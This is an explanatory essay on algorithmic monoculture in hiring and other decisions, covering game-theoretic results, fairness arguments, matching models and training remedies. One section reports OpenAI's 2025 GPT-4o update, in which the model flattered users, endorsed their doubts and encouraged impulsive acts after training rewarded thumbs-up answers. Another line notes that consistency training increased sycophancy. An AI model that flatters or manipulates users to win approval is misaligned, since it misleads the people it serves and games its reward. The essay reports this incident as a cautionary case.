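Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 6 and 2 to whichever firm gets them. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's recruiter usually ranks the candidates correctly, but 20% of the time he puts the best one last. An algorithm makes this mistake only 5% of the time.

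If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate in 5% of cases and hire the other two. If each uses its own recruiter, they miss her only if both recruiters overlook her, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| Firm's own choice | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 7.84 | 7.66 |
| Algorithm | 8.26 | 7.80 |

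A firm gets a better hire on average with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each averages 7.80 instead of the 7.84 they would have averaged with two recruiters. The two firms do best together when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, because then both overlook the best candidate only 1% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top-ranked candidate in a ranking must be better on average than the one ranked second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off combined.

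The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another example the total fell by about 4%. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. A sufficiently accurate algorithm improves hiring even when everyone uses it. In the example above, an error rate below 4% would be enough.

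The simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that accuracy can matter more than independence. By the researchers' own ratings, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest model from each company, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Among the markets with language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

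### Whether exclusion everywhere wrongs the applicant

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose 2022 work on exclusion Kim and colleagues cite, argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who rejects people because of a double space in their letters loses good workers, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests well. Racial discrimination and broken promises are wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness.

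Creel and Hellman argue that when many employers use the same arbitrary rule, an applicant it rejects loses a large share of her opportunities. A harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a sensible rule may not be sufficiently justified if it serves only the employers' interests. Creel and Hellman therefore want to stop the same exclusion from recurring everywhere, rather than search for every arbitrary rule. They add that an algorithm can pass the usual fairness tests, which compare groups, and still reject the same person repeatedly.

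Peng and Garg (2023) argue in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that sharing an algorithm need not leave more people without jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed and firms fill them all, sharing changes who goes without a job but not how many people do.

In their model, a firm sees each applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms either share one such score per applicant or each draw their own. All firms end up with the same hiring bar, and each applicant takes her favorite offer. With a shared score, an applicant who clears the bar at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets her first choice. With separate scores, an applicant needs to clear the bar at only one firm, so her best score determines whether she gets a job.

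Suppose that half the applicants are strong, with a value of 1, and half are weak, with a value of 0. Scoring errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 25 firms together have jobs for half the applicants. If the firms share one score for each applicant, the hiring bar is 0.5, and 69% of strong applicants and 31% of weak ones get jobs. If each firm scores separately, every applicant has 25 chances to clear the bar, so it rises to about 2.5, and the figures become 84% and 16%. A shared score would do as well only if its errors were half as large. Peng and Garg prove that with enough firms, separate scores select almost only the best applicants, if very large errors are rare enough.

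Firms that share a model therefore lose good workers, and more strong applicants are left without a job, 31% rather than 16% in this example. But applicants do better on average, because those who get jobs get the ones they most want. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 single openings, where applicants got the jobs they ranked highest when all firms used one model.

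Sharing a model also reduces the advantage of applying to many places. People who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who applied to one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. This matters for fairness because applications take time and money. Peng and Garg report that US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

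Peng and Garg's reply to the worry about exclusion assumes a fixed number of places, which is roughly true of college admissions and many jobs, less plausible for loans, and not true of medical advice. If a model wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, no other patient necessarily benefits. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that Peng and Garg also assume a final matching of applicants to firms without specifying how the market reaches it. If 20 firms invite the same few people and have no time for another round, some jobs could stay empty.

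An average gain also doesn't answer Creel and Hellman's objection, which is about individuals. In the example, 16% of strong applicants fail to find a job when each firm uses its own score. If firms judged them afresh a year later, in a similar market, only about 2.5% would fail both times. With a fixed shared score, 31% would fail the first time, and all of them would fail again. Peng and Garg also leave open whether a shared algorithm spreads racial or economic bias.

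### One update for every user

A fixed score stays the same until someone changes the model, but that change can reach every copy at once. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on what followed, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the reward that had limited the flattery.

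Before the release, automated tests of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

This was a bias rather than noise, and it was unrelated to spaces or typing errors. As with prompt formats, good results for separate changes did not predict the result of combining them. A manager who gives her staff bad advice also causes many similar errors, but employees take up new advice at different speeds and some ignore it, whereas all the copies of GPT-4o changed within about a day.

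Simultaneous errors are a particular problem for insurance, which depends on most policyholders not having a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through mistaken decisions. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the firms use one model and the losses come from a single fault in it, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The average is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay a hundred times that amount in one year.

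### What shared errors make easier

The GPT-4o update spread quickly because one model served millions of users, and for the same reason OpenAI could reverse it faster than any bank could correct the habits of thousands of clerks. On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, and OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

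Testing also takes less work when all copies make the same errors. Finding a mistake that occurs in one file out of 10,000 takes about 30,000 test files. A bank could run these through a model before using it, and the result would hold for every copy of that version. To learn as much about each of a thousand clerks, the bank would need 30 million test readings. It could also test the model on many wordings of each file.

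But even a large test finds only the problems it checks for. OpenAI could have run millions more of its existing tests without measuring sycophancy, because none of them checked for it. Releasing a new version to a small share of users for longer gives unexpected problems time to appear before they affect everyone. After the incident, OpenAI said it would in some cases add an early phase in which volunteers try new versions and give feedback.

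Tests of one firm's system can also miss a problem that exists only across firms. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied what happens when several companies use the same algorithm. Each company's audit could show a reasonable rejection rate even if every company rejected the same people.

### Several models and random choice

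Using different models is the most direct way to reduce shared exclusion. In the hiring simulation, it cut the share of applicants who got no interviews from 75% to about 20%. However, a firm may lose accuracy if it can't use the best model available, and different models still share many errors.

Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random among several models of about equal accuracy. Such models often give different results for the same person, so one may reject a qualified applicant whom another accepts.

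Suppose three of ten such models reject a qualified applicant. If all firms use the same one of the ten, she has a 30% chance of being rejected everywhere. If five firms each pick a model at random, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Random choice would not help someone whom all ten models reject.

However, randomization can bring back noise. If a firm draws a new model for each applicant, two people with equivalent files may get different answers. The firm can avoid this by drawing one model and using it for all its applicants. Equivalent applicants to that firm then get the same treatment, apart from differences caused by wording. A rejected applicant still has a separate chance at other firms.

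### Training for consistency

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer to equivalent inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for this approach without new experiments, point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately. A model can therefore do well in training without anyone checking whether its answers to related prompts fit together. They propose adding a score for pairs or larger groups of answers. In one version, training maximizes

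fit to the usual training goals + λ × average of φ

Here φ is 0 if the answers to two related prompts are consistent and −1 if they are not, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If a model approves a loan file in 70% of the file's wordings, two randomly chosen wordings lead to different decisions 42% of the time, so φ averages −0.42. Training pushes this average toward zero. The same method can cover relations other than equality, such as requiring a model that accepts a statement to reject its opposite.

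A model could be perfectly consistent by rejecting every applicant, so Pres and colleagues keep the usual training goals in the formula. They also accept that enforcing consistency could make a model worse at tasks where the answer should depend on context. They cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built for the experiment.

Successful consistency training would make a model treat equivalent files alike, but it could also remove second chances. Suppose 20 firms use the same model, each with a different, randomly chosen wording of an application, and the model rejects the applicant in 30% of wordings. At least one firm will almost certainly accept her. After consistency training, all 20 firms should make the same decision, whether that is to accept or reject her.

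### Training for errors that differ

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several models, each accurate on its own, so that they rarely all fail on the same person. Its results are mathematical and concern simple yes-or-no classifiers rather than language models.

Training a model often involves random choices, such as its starting values, and some of these choices may produce a model that gets a particular person wrong. In that case, training again with new random choices helps. But if the training data are unrepresentative for that person, most models trained on those data will fail in the same way.

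A group missing from the data illustrates the second cause. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing nobody from the group. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and 0.7% with 5,000. If the group is missing, every model trained on the sample may reject the group's members. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every training method needs this extra data.

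If a developer has enough data, the simplest remedy is to train each model on a separate part. When a single model has a 10% chance of misjudging a person, three models trained on separate samples of the same size have a 0.1% chance of all misjudging her. Splitting can help even if it leaves each model with less data. If a rule the models could learn fits the data perfectly, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one model trained on all the data and used for both decisions.

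Models can also share all their data if the training method is stable, which here means that with the same random choices it gives a person the same verdict on most fresh samples of data. Let q be the chance that one training run gets her wrong, and s the chance that its verdict on her changes between two samples. If q is below one half, the chance that k runs on the same data all get her wrong is at most

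(2q + √s)ᵏ

for a share of at least 1 − √s of possible samples. With q = 0.1, s = 0.01 and k = 5, the bound is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Stability seems an odd way to produce variety, but it means that errors come mainly from the random choices, which each run makes anew. Very stable training needs so much data, however, that Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data unless a developer needs stability for another reason.

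They warn that extra models give "false security" without independent data. If a bank's records contain no seasonal workers who repaid their loans, ten more models trained on those records may all reject such applicants. The bank would do better to get records from a lender that has served seasonal workers.
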